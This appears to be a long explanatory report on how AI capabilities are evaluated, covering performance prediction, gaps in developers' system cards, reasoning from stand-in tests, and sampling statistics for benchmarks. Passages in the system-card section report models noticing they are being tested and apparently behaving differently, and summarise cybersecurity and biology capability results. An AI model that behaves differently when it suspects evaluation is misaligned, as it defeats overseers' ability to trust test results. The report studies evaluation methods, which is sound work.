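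Predictions also got worse for the strongest models. The AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the general decline to benchmarks that cover too few combinations of demands and contain too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often. This problem should be worse for today's models, which are far stronger than o1. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much more powerful models and agents, and plans to extend the scales to level 10.

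In August 2026, researchers proposed applying such profiles to workplace tasks, but existing results provide little direct evidence that this would work. The ADeLe questions are text only and exclude tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones. The ADeLe researchers then removed about a quarter of the remaining questions, mostly because the question was ambiguous or subjective, the official answer looked wrong, or two AI graders disagreed on the marking. Writing a sales proposal from a vague email would have been excluded on nearly all of these grounds. A workplace version would need ratings for tasks like that and a reliable way to judge whether the model had succeeded.

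A 2025 study of probabilistic prediction also offers evidence against predicting performance from subject alone. Models' performance varied widely between tasks that used the same data and so covered the same subject, which means subject expertise can't explain the differences. This does not refute ADeLe, because its other scales might distinguish the tasks, but it suggests that a high score for medical knowledge may not predict performance on every medical task.

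### Who decides what is demanding?

The method depends on GPT-4o's ratings, so the researchers compared some of them with human ratings. Five of the researchers rated 900 examples, with three people rating each one, and discussed the larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's average agreement with that consensus was 0.86. Before the discussion, the raters' agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.83. All five raters helped write the paper, so outsiders might interpret the scales differently.

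Some ratings were clearly doubtful. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilization at 4 for its demand for applied sciences, while the human consensus was 0. Perhaps the human raters considered it purely natural science. But the choice of rater made little difference to the predictions overall. The AUC on new benchmarks was 0.74 with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, another large model, and 0.71 with ratings from a much smaller Llama model.

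More fundamentally, the scales may project human ideas of difficulty onto AI models, because they come from human psychology and rate a demand as higher when fewer people could meet it. ADeLe partly avoids this problem by basing its predictions on the model's record. If a model does unusually well on questions rated 5 for logic and badly on those rated 3, the random forest can learn that pattern, although the ability profile can't show it because it is based on curves in which success falls as demand rises.

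Neither can learn about a difficulty that no scale measures. Zhou and colleagues note that two very similar wordings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and fails the other. The question about walking to the car wash would presumably get low ratings on every scale, so ADeLe would predict a high chance of success. The scales are probably better at predicting failures that people would understand than the strange ones that make models' abilities jagged.

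Spatial and physical reasoning may be another weak point. Among questions where it was the highest demand, success rates did not fall as its rating rose, whereas they did in the same comparison for each of the other 17 scales. The researchers attribute this to how little the benchmarks test it. Another possible explanation is that people and models find different spatial questions hard. The data do not distinguish between the two.

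Governments could instead use the AI capability scales that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published in 2025. Experts assign levels on these scales to AI systems directly. The ADeLe Team considers its own approach more robust because it tests the scales against models' real answers, but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and may suit policymakers. The team seems to understate how much the initial choice of scales matters, saying it matters little as long as researchers check how well the scales predict performance. When Zhou and colleagues rated the same questions with Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational goals into six levels from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, the AUC on familiar tasks was only 0.66, lower than when they rated how hard each question was.

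### Reading the task or asking the model

An evaluator could skip the ratings and predict success from the text of each question. The fine-tuned language model in the table did this by learning from one model's past results which questions that model tended to get right. It matched the ratings on familiar tasks but did worse on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned features of the wording that helped predict success only in the benchmarks it had seen. Training took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

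People do not seem to be good at predicting a model's performance from the text of a task. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people's predictions of GPT-4's answers were only slightly better than chance. The same review describes a more encouraging result from 2022, in which a small language model learned to identify nearly half of a larger model's failures before the larger model ran. A company could use such a predictor to send a person the questions that the larger model is likely to get wrong.

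Asking a model whether it will succeed requires no ratings or training data. In tests published in December 2025, models were overconfident about their chances but had some ability to distinguish tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. A model that gives itself a 95% chance on every task it completes and an 85% chance on every task it fails is badly overconfident about the failures, but its estimates separate the two groups perfectly (an AUC of 1). Someone who took those estimates at face value would delegate both kinds of task, unless a record of the model's past estimates and results had taught them to treat 85% as a warning.

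Predictors that learn from past results may still do better than the model's own estimate. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 tasks in which outside predictors beat the models' own confidence. They also had GPT-4o rate how hard each question was, which provides a small test of whether it has special knowledge of its own weaknesses. The ratings predicted GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks with an AUC of 0.77, but they predicted Llama 3.1 405B's success equally well, so they seem to reflect what is hard for large models in general. Asking GPT-4o directly about its own chances might reveal more self-knowledge.

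## What do current evaluations leave untested, and what do their authors conclude about it?

Developers test new models most closely where mistakes or misuse could do the most harm, which leaves much everyday work with little testing. They usually caution that good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee it in another. Their reasoning is weaker when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it did badly on a safer or easier task. A model with uneven skills can fail the easier task and still manage the harder one, and one leading model's results already include examples of this.

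### What two developers test

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied a model released in September. Large parts of the card concern behaviour rather than skill, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it and stays within its instructions. The main tests of skill cover health questions, factual accuracy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Four other areas get thinner treatment:

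| Area | What OpenAI tests | What remains thin |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Health, biology, cybersecurity and AI research, with no separate results by human language | Whether the results hold outside English |
| Vision | Whether answers to harmful requests with images are safe, plus some virology questions with pictures | How well the model interprets images in ordinary work |
| Long tasks | Research bugs that took people hours or days to fix, and attacks on software lasting up to 41 hours | Long tasks outside computing |
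| Work with other people | Simulated office tasks, scored on whether the model does something unwanted | Whether people and the model do good work together |

The cybersecurity tests also leave out teamwork between people and the model. OpenAI notes that people who use AI to look for software flaws normally direct the work themselves, but it forbade its experts to offer Astra any ideas or knowledge because it wanted to find out what the model could do alone. The results therefore do not show how much a skilled attacker could achieve with Astra's help, which may be more than either could achieve alone.

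Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so when it declines such a task, this doesn't show whether the underlying model could do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the next version's card, which covers biological threats, autonomy, cybersecurity, harmful requests, influence campaigns and the safety of agents. Most of these topics also appear in OpenAI's card. Choosing topics for their danger is sensible if the aim is to prevent disasters, but it doesn't give a representative sample of the work people give a model.

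Developers cannot close every gap by adding tests. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that users can combine tasks however they like, such as by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. Tasks that vary in 3 ways, with 10 options each, produce 1,000 combinations to test, and tasks that vary in 10 ways produce 10 billion. Burden concludes that evaluation is always a form of prediction, because its purpose is to show how a system will do on tasks outside the test.

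### How developers word their conclusions

OpenAI describes its capability results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompting, further training or longer attempts could reveal more. It writes that finding no failures in its obedience tests "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings". It also says that Astra's success at speeding up the training of a small language model does not show that it can run training at the largest scale.

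OpenAI was similarly cautious before it had finished testing Astra's cybersecurity skills. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and later concluded that Astra had reached it.

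The negative conclusions are harder to justify. OpenAI decided that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology and did not reach High in AI self-improvement. But a lower bound can only show that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. On one biology test, Astra scored 0.53 and the threshold was 0.60. If 0.53 is a lower bound, the model's best possible score could be above the threshold. To rule that out, OpenAI must also assume that its tests brought out nearly everything the model could do, and it doesn't estimate how much they might have missed.

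Refusals show how large the difference can be. One biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%, which is equivalent to 38 right answers. It also declined to answer fully on about 16 questions and got 6 wrong. The result depends on what an evaluator does with those 16:

- If they count as wrong, the score is 38/60, or 63%.
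- If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 38/44, or 86%.
- If they count as right, it is 54/60, or 90%.

OpenAI uses the 90% figure when it compares Astra with the threshold, which is the cautious choice for a dangerous skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores. A reader who saw only the 63% would think the model fell well short of the experts.

Developers also have to judge how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In a separate simulation of coding work, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious problems with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded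 tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers examine the model's internal workings for suspicions of being tested that it doesn't write down. They found that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how these suspicions change the model's behaviour. Without an estimate, readers cannot tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

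### Does strength in one skill imply strength in the next?

Benchmark scores tend to correlate, which gives some support to an assumption evaluators often make, that a model with strong test results is also good at skills they didn't test. But a model can be good at one skill and bad at another even when the two seem closely related.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the recent trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, which is a clear jump in exploiting flaws.

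The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The best models no longer had room to improve on the available benchmarks, so Epoch looked at how many flaws organizations reported. At 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partner organizations up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

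Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Its skill at exploitation helps with this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Its strength in exploiting flaws therefore carried over to part of the work of finding them, but not all of it.

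Astra's results are uneven within cybersecurity too. The security company Irregular gave it short challenges in three areas. According to OpenAI, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated attacks on networks and 52% in avoiding detection. An evaluator who predicted the third result from the first two would have greatly overestimated it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks in which a model must find its way through a series of machines and weaknesses. AISI says these lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected network, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. Its December 2026 test also had no active defenders. Success in such a test shows that a model can carry out the whole attack if nobody interferes.

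A simple calculation shows how much interference could matter. Suppose that an attack takes 20 steps, and that each step has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who stops it. A model that always succeeds on the undefended network would then succeed on the defended one with probability:

0.95^20 = 36%

If each step independently has a 1% chance of triggering an alert, a model has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without one. If the chance of an alert is 20% per step, that falls to about 1%. A test without defenders doesn't show which alert rate is closer to the real one. Failure on such a test would be more informative, because a model that cannot get through an undefended network with plenty of time and resources is unlikely to get through a defended one.

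Astra's cybersecurity results were a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it would have been wrong to infer from them that Astra was much better at everything in biology. The two models scored practically the same at predicting how altered viral shells behave (0.528 for Astra and 0.529 for Sol). SecureBio found that Astra had its highest score yet on a test of practical virology, roughly matched Sol on a test about human pathogens, and did worse than Sol on a third biology test (61.6% compared with 67.6%).

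### When the easier task is not easier for the model

Dangerous abilities are hard to test directly because the test itself could be harmful, as when a model is asked to design a pathogen. Developers therefore use stand-ins, which are safer or simpler tasks that require some of the same skills. They reason that a model that fails the stand-in cannot do the dangerous task. This holds if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the stand-in, if the model failed because it lacks that ability, and if it has no other way to reach the same result.

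OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology show how the reasoning can go wrong. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats. The thresholds come from the performance of human experts:

| What the questions cover | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
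| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The questions on published procedures involve obvious errors in well-known methods, while those on unpublished procedures involve subtler errors and depend on hands-on experience. The experts did better on the published procedures, as one would expect, but Astra did better on the unpublished ones. If OpenAI had used only the published procedures, it could have concluded that Astra must fall short of the experts on hard problems because it fell short on easy ones.

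The comparison is imperfect because different experts took the two tests and the questions differ in more than difficulty, but it fits the idea of a jagged profile well. OpenAI avoided the mistake by using several tests. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High.

Irregular's cybersecurity results are similar. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the company's easy challenges, 15% of its medium ones and 17% of its hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so an evaluator who saw a model fail most of the medium challenges would have had no good reason to expect it to do worse on the hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the highest difficulty level.

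A model may also reach the goal by another route. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw in part of a web browser and asked it to exploit that flaw. Astra failed, but then took control of the program through a different flaw it had learned about in training. This should count as a failure if the test is meant to measure how well the model can exploit a flaw it has just learned about, but as a success if the test is meant to show whether the software is safe from the model. Some benchmarks give credit only when the model uses the intended flaw. This makes sense for measuring a skill but can understate the danger, since an attacker could use any flaw that works.

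Even a score of zero can be misleading. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the model, Astra, had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one was right, and it scored 0%. If naming the right protein was enough for credit, someone who picked one at random would have scored about 20%, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the question as well as how much it knew. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer.

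### How much a failed stand-in should reassure

The most important conclusion based on stand-in tests concerns the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had Astra predict laboratory results in four tests: how altered viral shells behave, how changes to a human protein affect it, how well certain viruses enter cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. Astra missed the threshold on all four. For the protein test, OpenAI reasons that "low performance on this task may indicate limited Critical capabilities", because the task is more constrained than open-ended design.

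A more constrained task is not necessarily easier for a model. OpenAI also describes two of these skills as ways to reduce trial and error, which suggests that they would save a designer work but may not be essential. SecureBio's results give another reason for caution, because a model that is poor at predicting biological results might be able to build a tool that predicts them better. Asked to rebuild specialized biology models from published papers, a version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. However, OpenAI let the model use software tools in at least two of its four tests, so it had some opportunity to build such a tool and still fell short.

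The effect of a jagged profile on this reasoning can be calculated. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the stand-in 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it with probability f. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is:

0.3f / (0.3f + 0.7 × 0.95)

If the dangerous task almost always requires the stand-in skill, f might be 10%, and the chance that the model can do the task falls from 30% to 4%. If the model's skills are so uneven that f is 50%, the chance falls only to 18%.

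Several failed tests are more reassuring than one only if the model could fail them for different reasons. With f at 50%, four independent failures lower the chance to about 3%. If one weakness, such as difficulty in predicting numbers from laboratory data, causes all four failures, the chance stays at 18%. This is a concern for OpenAI's four tests because they all measure skills related to biological design, one of five obstacles to such a threat that OpenAI and its advisers have identified. The others are coming up with ideas, laboratory assistance, help with operations and laboratory automation. Testing one obstacle is sufficient if nobody could get past it without the model's help, but an expert might already have the design skills and need help with something else.

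Results can also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, meaning software with all its protections in place. OpenAI's experts let up to 64 copies of the model work together on a hardened browser. After 29 hours they broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later they broke into the official release. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently or given the model different amounts of time and computing power. A reader who had seen only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra lacked the ability.

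### What to conclude when there is no test

A stricter rule is that nobody should claim that a model has or lacks an ability without testing for it. OpenAI follows this rule in places. For example, it says that none of its measurements capture how often its agents contact other agents working for the same user, although it has noticed them doing so. Burden warns that being overconfident that a model lacks a trait, such as deceptiveness, is as much a risk as being overconfident that it is safe, and considers the two the same mistake.

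The rule is too strict when taken literally, because an evaluator can make a rough prediction from other benchmarks if the margin of error is wide enough. Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark for finding flaws, but it reached a cautious judgment from reported flaws, companies' experiences and what earlier models could do.

For dangerous abilities, evaluators' default assumption until tests settle the question may matter more than their estimate. A developer that adds safeguards only after tests show that an ability exists would not act on an 18% chance, but one that keeps safeguards in place until tests rule the ability out would. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the second approach in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. They call the general problem an "evidence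 dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

The biology tests also don't measure what a novice could do with the model's help, which is what the High level concerns. Their written questions measure what the model knows. The novice has to ask the right questions, understand the answers and do the laboratory work by hand. A model could outscore most experts on the written questions and still be of limited use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. It could also be more useful than its score would indicate if it is patient and can correct mistakes as they happen. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies of people doing laboratory work may change its conclusion.

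### Do the tests measure what they are supposed to?

All of these inferences start from a test score, so they can be no better than the test. Burden distinguishes construct validity from *external validity*, which is whether a test's results hold outside the conditions in which researchers designed it. A written intelligence test may work well for people, but a dog would score zero because it cannot read.

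Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence often fail to predict how well models do practical tasks. They compare models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer, and find that people do not always prefer the model with the higher puzzle score. Puzzle scores could still be useful, because even two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 would rank many pairs of models differently. Their stronger point is that two models can have the same average score even though one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest ones.

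OpenAI found several faults in its own tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects the score is too high because the model had learned about some of those flaws in training. It therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the training data ended. OpenAI also found that the automatic grader for another cybersecurity benchmark was unreliable at checking whether a model had found the right flaw. It found, too, that an earlier test of AI research skills contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

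Unsolvable tasks can lower a score considerably. ExploitGym is another cybersecurity benchmark, and its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its tasks are possible, according to Epoch AI. If the figure is 65%, a model that solves half of the tasks has solved 77% of the possible ones.

The most useful check is whether a test predicts results on other tests or in real work. Burden calls this *predictive validity* and thinks evaluators should put it first. OpenAI reports that improvements on HealthBench Professional, a set of health questions for clinicians, have predicted improvements on its other unpublished tests much better than older versions of HealthBench have. This kind of evidence would justify generalizing from a health score, but OpenAI gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how accurate the predictions are.

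### Do professional evaluators make the same mistakes?

The results of experiments on students and members of the public may not apply to the professionals who write system cards. Unlike a person who sees one right answer in an online survey, these professionals see many results, know about problems such as refusals and leaked questions, and often have a duty to look for failures. They also work in teams and publish their reasoning, so others can challenge it.

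Expertise may not fully protect professional evaluators, though, because automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. They can also build human projection into a test without noticing. When they choose a stand-in task because people find it easier than the dangerous one, they assume that the model will find it easier too. When they set a threshold at the level of a good human expert, they assume that a model that reaches it has the expert's other abilities. Astra's results on the two sets of laboratory procedures show that the first assumption can fail, and Mitchell's criticism of bar exams applies to the second.

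Expert judgment also directly affects the conclusions. OpenAI says the right thresholds are difficult to set for three of its four Critical biology tests. It chose those thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The experts had to say what score on a harmless task would be worrying, so they were in effect predicting an untested skill from a tested one. Their predictions are hard to check because that would require testing the dangerous ability directly.

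Professionals can also reach different conclusions because they have seen different parts of a model's profile. In Epoch AI's account, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, while curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Both may have been right about their own software. Some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen scores for an early version of Mythos, or for benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

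Researchers could test whether professionals generalize too much by asking them to predict a model's scores, with margins of error, on tests nobody has run yet. The tests should cover both ordinary skills and harmless stand-ins of varying difficulty. If professionals make the mistakes described above, they will overestimate models on skills closely related to a known strength, and they will be too confident that a model that failed an easy task will also fail a harder one.

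## Which sampling designs protect against inferring too much?

The safest designs test many distinct skills, include enough items for each important skill, and report each skill's results separately. Evaluators still have to infer how a model will do on untested tasks, but a good design lets them estimate how large a weakness the test could have missed. Developers and researchers have tried most parts of such a design, but seldom in the same benchmark.

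### Starting from the decision

An evaluator has to decide what claim the results should support before choosing any test items. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, build this into their definition of a capability. Their *task family*, T, contains every task the claim is supposed to cover, and each task combines a source of test items with a rule for judging the answers. The capability of a model f, written C_T(f), is some summary of its results across the whole family. Specifying T matters because the same model can be very capable over one family and poor over another.

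The right summary depends on the decision. A firm that can divide its bookkeeping between a model and its staff needs to know the model's expected error on each kind of task, which Wu and colleagues call the risk profile. A hospital that would use the model for everything may care more about the worst-case risk, which is the model's error on the task it does worst.

The decision also determines which tasks to leave out. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against basing a general benchmark on GDP shares or official lists of occupations, because they expect AI's first large revenues to come from a few valuable fields. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That is reasonable for someone tracking the most advanced models, but an insurer would learn little from the best model's score of 12%.

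### Frames drawn from paid work

A *sampling frame* is the list or description of tasks from which an evaluator draws test items. Two well-known benchmarks take theirs from paid work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They bought past projects from freelancers, added a few dozen from elsewhere, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

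The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% the following July, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update to the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Better models probably explain only part of the rise. No agent in the original study spent more than $30 on a project, whereas Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and had a second agent to criticize its work as a demanding client would.

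The index leaves out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to a client, working in a team or waiting to see results. They also excluded most legal work, for privacy reasons, and content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. An agent would probably do worse than average on work with client contact and better than average on writing, so the 41.3% could be too high or too low as an estimate for remote work in general.

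Even within the frame, the result depends on how much each project counts. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. An evaluator interested in the value of the work would use the lower figure.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used official statistics instead of a marketplace. The OpenAI team chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital occupations in each sector that earn the most in total, 44 in all. Experienced professionals based 30 tasks per occupation on their own work, for a total of 1,320. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. On a public subset of 220 tasks, the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, was judged at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of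 comparisons.

GDPval leaves out physical work, communication between people, and tasks that need proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Its instructions also include all the context, while real workers often have to find out what their client or manager wants. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that both benchmarks should track real usefulness, but that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs alone.

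A frame can be much larger or much smaller than these. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks, but included only text tasks that a language model could attempt. At the other extreme, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average. In Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its general index. These results are probably more useful than either public benchmark for Epoch's decisions about delegating work, but another employer would need to build its own frame.

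### Strata and how many items each one needs

After choosing a frame, the evaluator divides it into *strata*, which are groups of similar tasks to sample and report separately. It often makes more sense to separate image tasks from text tasks, or short tasks from long ones, than to divide tasks by subject, because subject is a weak guide to where models fail.

Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time in nine skills and 40% of the time in a tenth. A suite of 600 items has 12 on the tenth skill and 588 on the others. The expected overall score is:

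(0.95 × 588 + 0.40 × 12) / 600 = 93.9%

A reader who saw only this score would have no reason to suspect a weak skill. Reporting the tenth skill separately helps, but 12 items can't measure it well. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.40 and n = 12, the interval runs from 12% to 68%. The approximation is rough for so few items, and an exact method gives 15% to 72% for 5 successes out of 12. With 60 items, the approximate interval runs from 28% to 52%, which is narrow enough to show that the model is far worse at this skill than at the others.

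The extra 48 items barely reduce the precision of the other skills' scores. If every skill gets 60 items, the margin of error for each strong skill grows from about 5.3 points to 5.5. The overall score falls to 89.5%, although the model has not changed, because the weak skill now makes up a larger share of the test. An evaluator should therefore weight each stratum by its share of the work in question. If the weak skill accounts for 30% of a firm's tasks, the firm should expect a success rate of 78.5%.

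Giving each stratum the same number of items is sensible when every stratum matters. To estimate a single average accurately, survey statisticians allocate items to each stratum in proportion to its share of the work times the standard deviation of its results. Results vary most when success and failure are about equally likely. With ten equally common skills, this rule would put about 120 of the 600 items on the weak skill and 53 on each of the others. The evaluator does not know at the start which skill is weak, so a small pilot helps in allocating the remaining items.

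Existing benchmarks often have too few items per category to measure a model's skill in each one. The Remote Labor Index averages about ten projects per category. If Fable 5.2's 41.3% covers all 240 projects, the margin of error puts its overall rate between about 35% and 48%. With only ten projects, a score of 41% in a single category could reflect a true rate anywhere from 11% to 72%. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation. A model that matched the expert on all five might still have a success rate of only 55% in that occupation, since a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of five successes in a row.

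*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results for each of 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, with five items per task. People got 96.1% right, GPT-5.5 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 only 3.5%, despite Fable's strength at coding. The gap between people and the models is too large to doubt. But GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 tasks, and zero out of five is consistent with a success rate as high as 45%. The benchmark therefore shows that GPT-5.5 is weak at these tasks overall, but five items per task are too few to show reliably which ones it is worst at.

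### Finding weak skills that nobody has listed

In the worked example, the evaluator already knew that the tenth skill existed. If weak skills could be anywhere, the best protection is to choose skills at random from as long a list as possible. If a share w of all skills is weak, the chance that k random skills include none of them is:

(1 − w)^k

If 5% of a model's skills are weak, a random sample of 20 skills has a 36% chance of including none of the weak ones. The sample needs 59 skills to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

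The *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how common failures could be when a test finds none. If n independent checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a failure rate of 3/n would produce n successes in a row only about 5% of the time. Finding no weak skills among 60 therefore suggests that no more than about 5% of skills are weak.

Mazeika and colleagues checked their reviewers with this kind of reasoning. Two of the researchers re-examined 50 random comparisons and found none in which the reviewers had wrongly rejected the AI's work. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of wrongful rejections at 6%, and the exact figure is 5.8%. How reassuring that limit is depends on the size of the rate being measured, and the best agent's automation rate was only 2.5%. If reviewers had wrongly rejected 5.8% of its work, the true rate would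 have been about 8%.

These calculations assume that testing a weak skill always reveals it, which is nearly true even with only a few items per skill. Suppose the evaluator spreads 600 items over 120 random skills, five on each, and flags every skill with two or more failures. With the success rates above, this would flag 91% of the weak skills and only 2% of the strong ones. If 5% of skills are weak, the evaluator should find five or six of them, along with two or three false alarms, and can then test all the flagged skills more thoroughly. If the evaluator instead puts all 600 items on ten random skills, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is weak.

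### Why 600 items can be worth only 32

Testing many skills also gives a more accurate average, because items from the same skill tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between skills. With m items per skill, N items are worth only:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 600 items come from ten skills and ρ is 0.3, they are worth 600 / 18.7, or about 32. More items from the same ten skills would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 33. But 600 items from 120 skills, five on each, are worth about 273.

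A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. If 5% of skills have a success rate of 40% and the rest 95%, ρ is 0.2, and 600 items from ten skills give about as much information as 47 independent ones. This reduction applies only to conclusions about skills beyond the ten, so every item counts in full if the evaluator cares only about those ten.

Skills are not the only source of variation. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s, deals with several at once. An evaluator first estimates how much results vary between skills, between items within a skill and between repeated attempts at the same item. These estimates then show how many of each the test needs. With s skills, i items per skill and r attempts per item:

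error variance = V_skill / s + V_item / (s × i) + V_attempt / (s × i × r)

For illustration, let the three variances be 0.015, 0.04 and 0.02:

| Skills | Items per skill | Attempts per item | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 600 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 60 | 5 | 3,000 | 4.0 points |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 600 | 1.5 points |

Running the same test five times barely changes the error, while spreading the same number of answers over more skills cuts it by more than half.

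Graders and test conditions can add variation too. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time on GDPval but 94% on the automation rate, so extra graders help more on GDPval. Test conditions can matter even more. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model got both scores on a test in the ARC-AGI series, depending on the software that connected it to the test and on its reasoning effort. A margin of error calculated from a single setup would not include that difference.

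### One test for several groups of users

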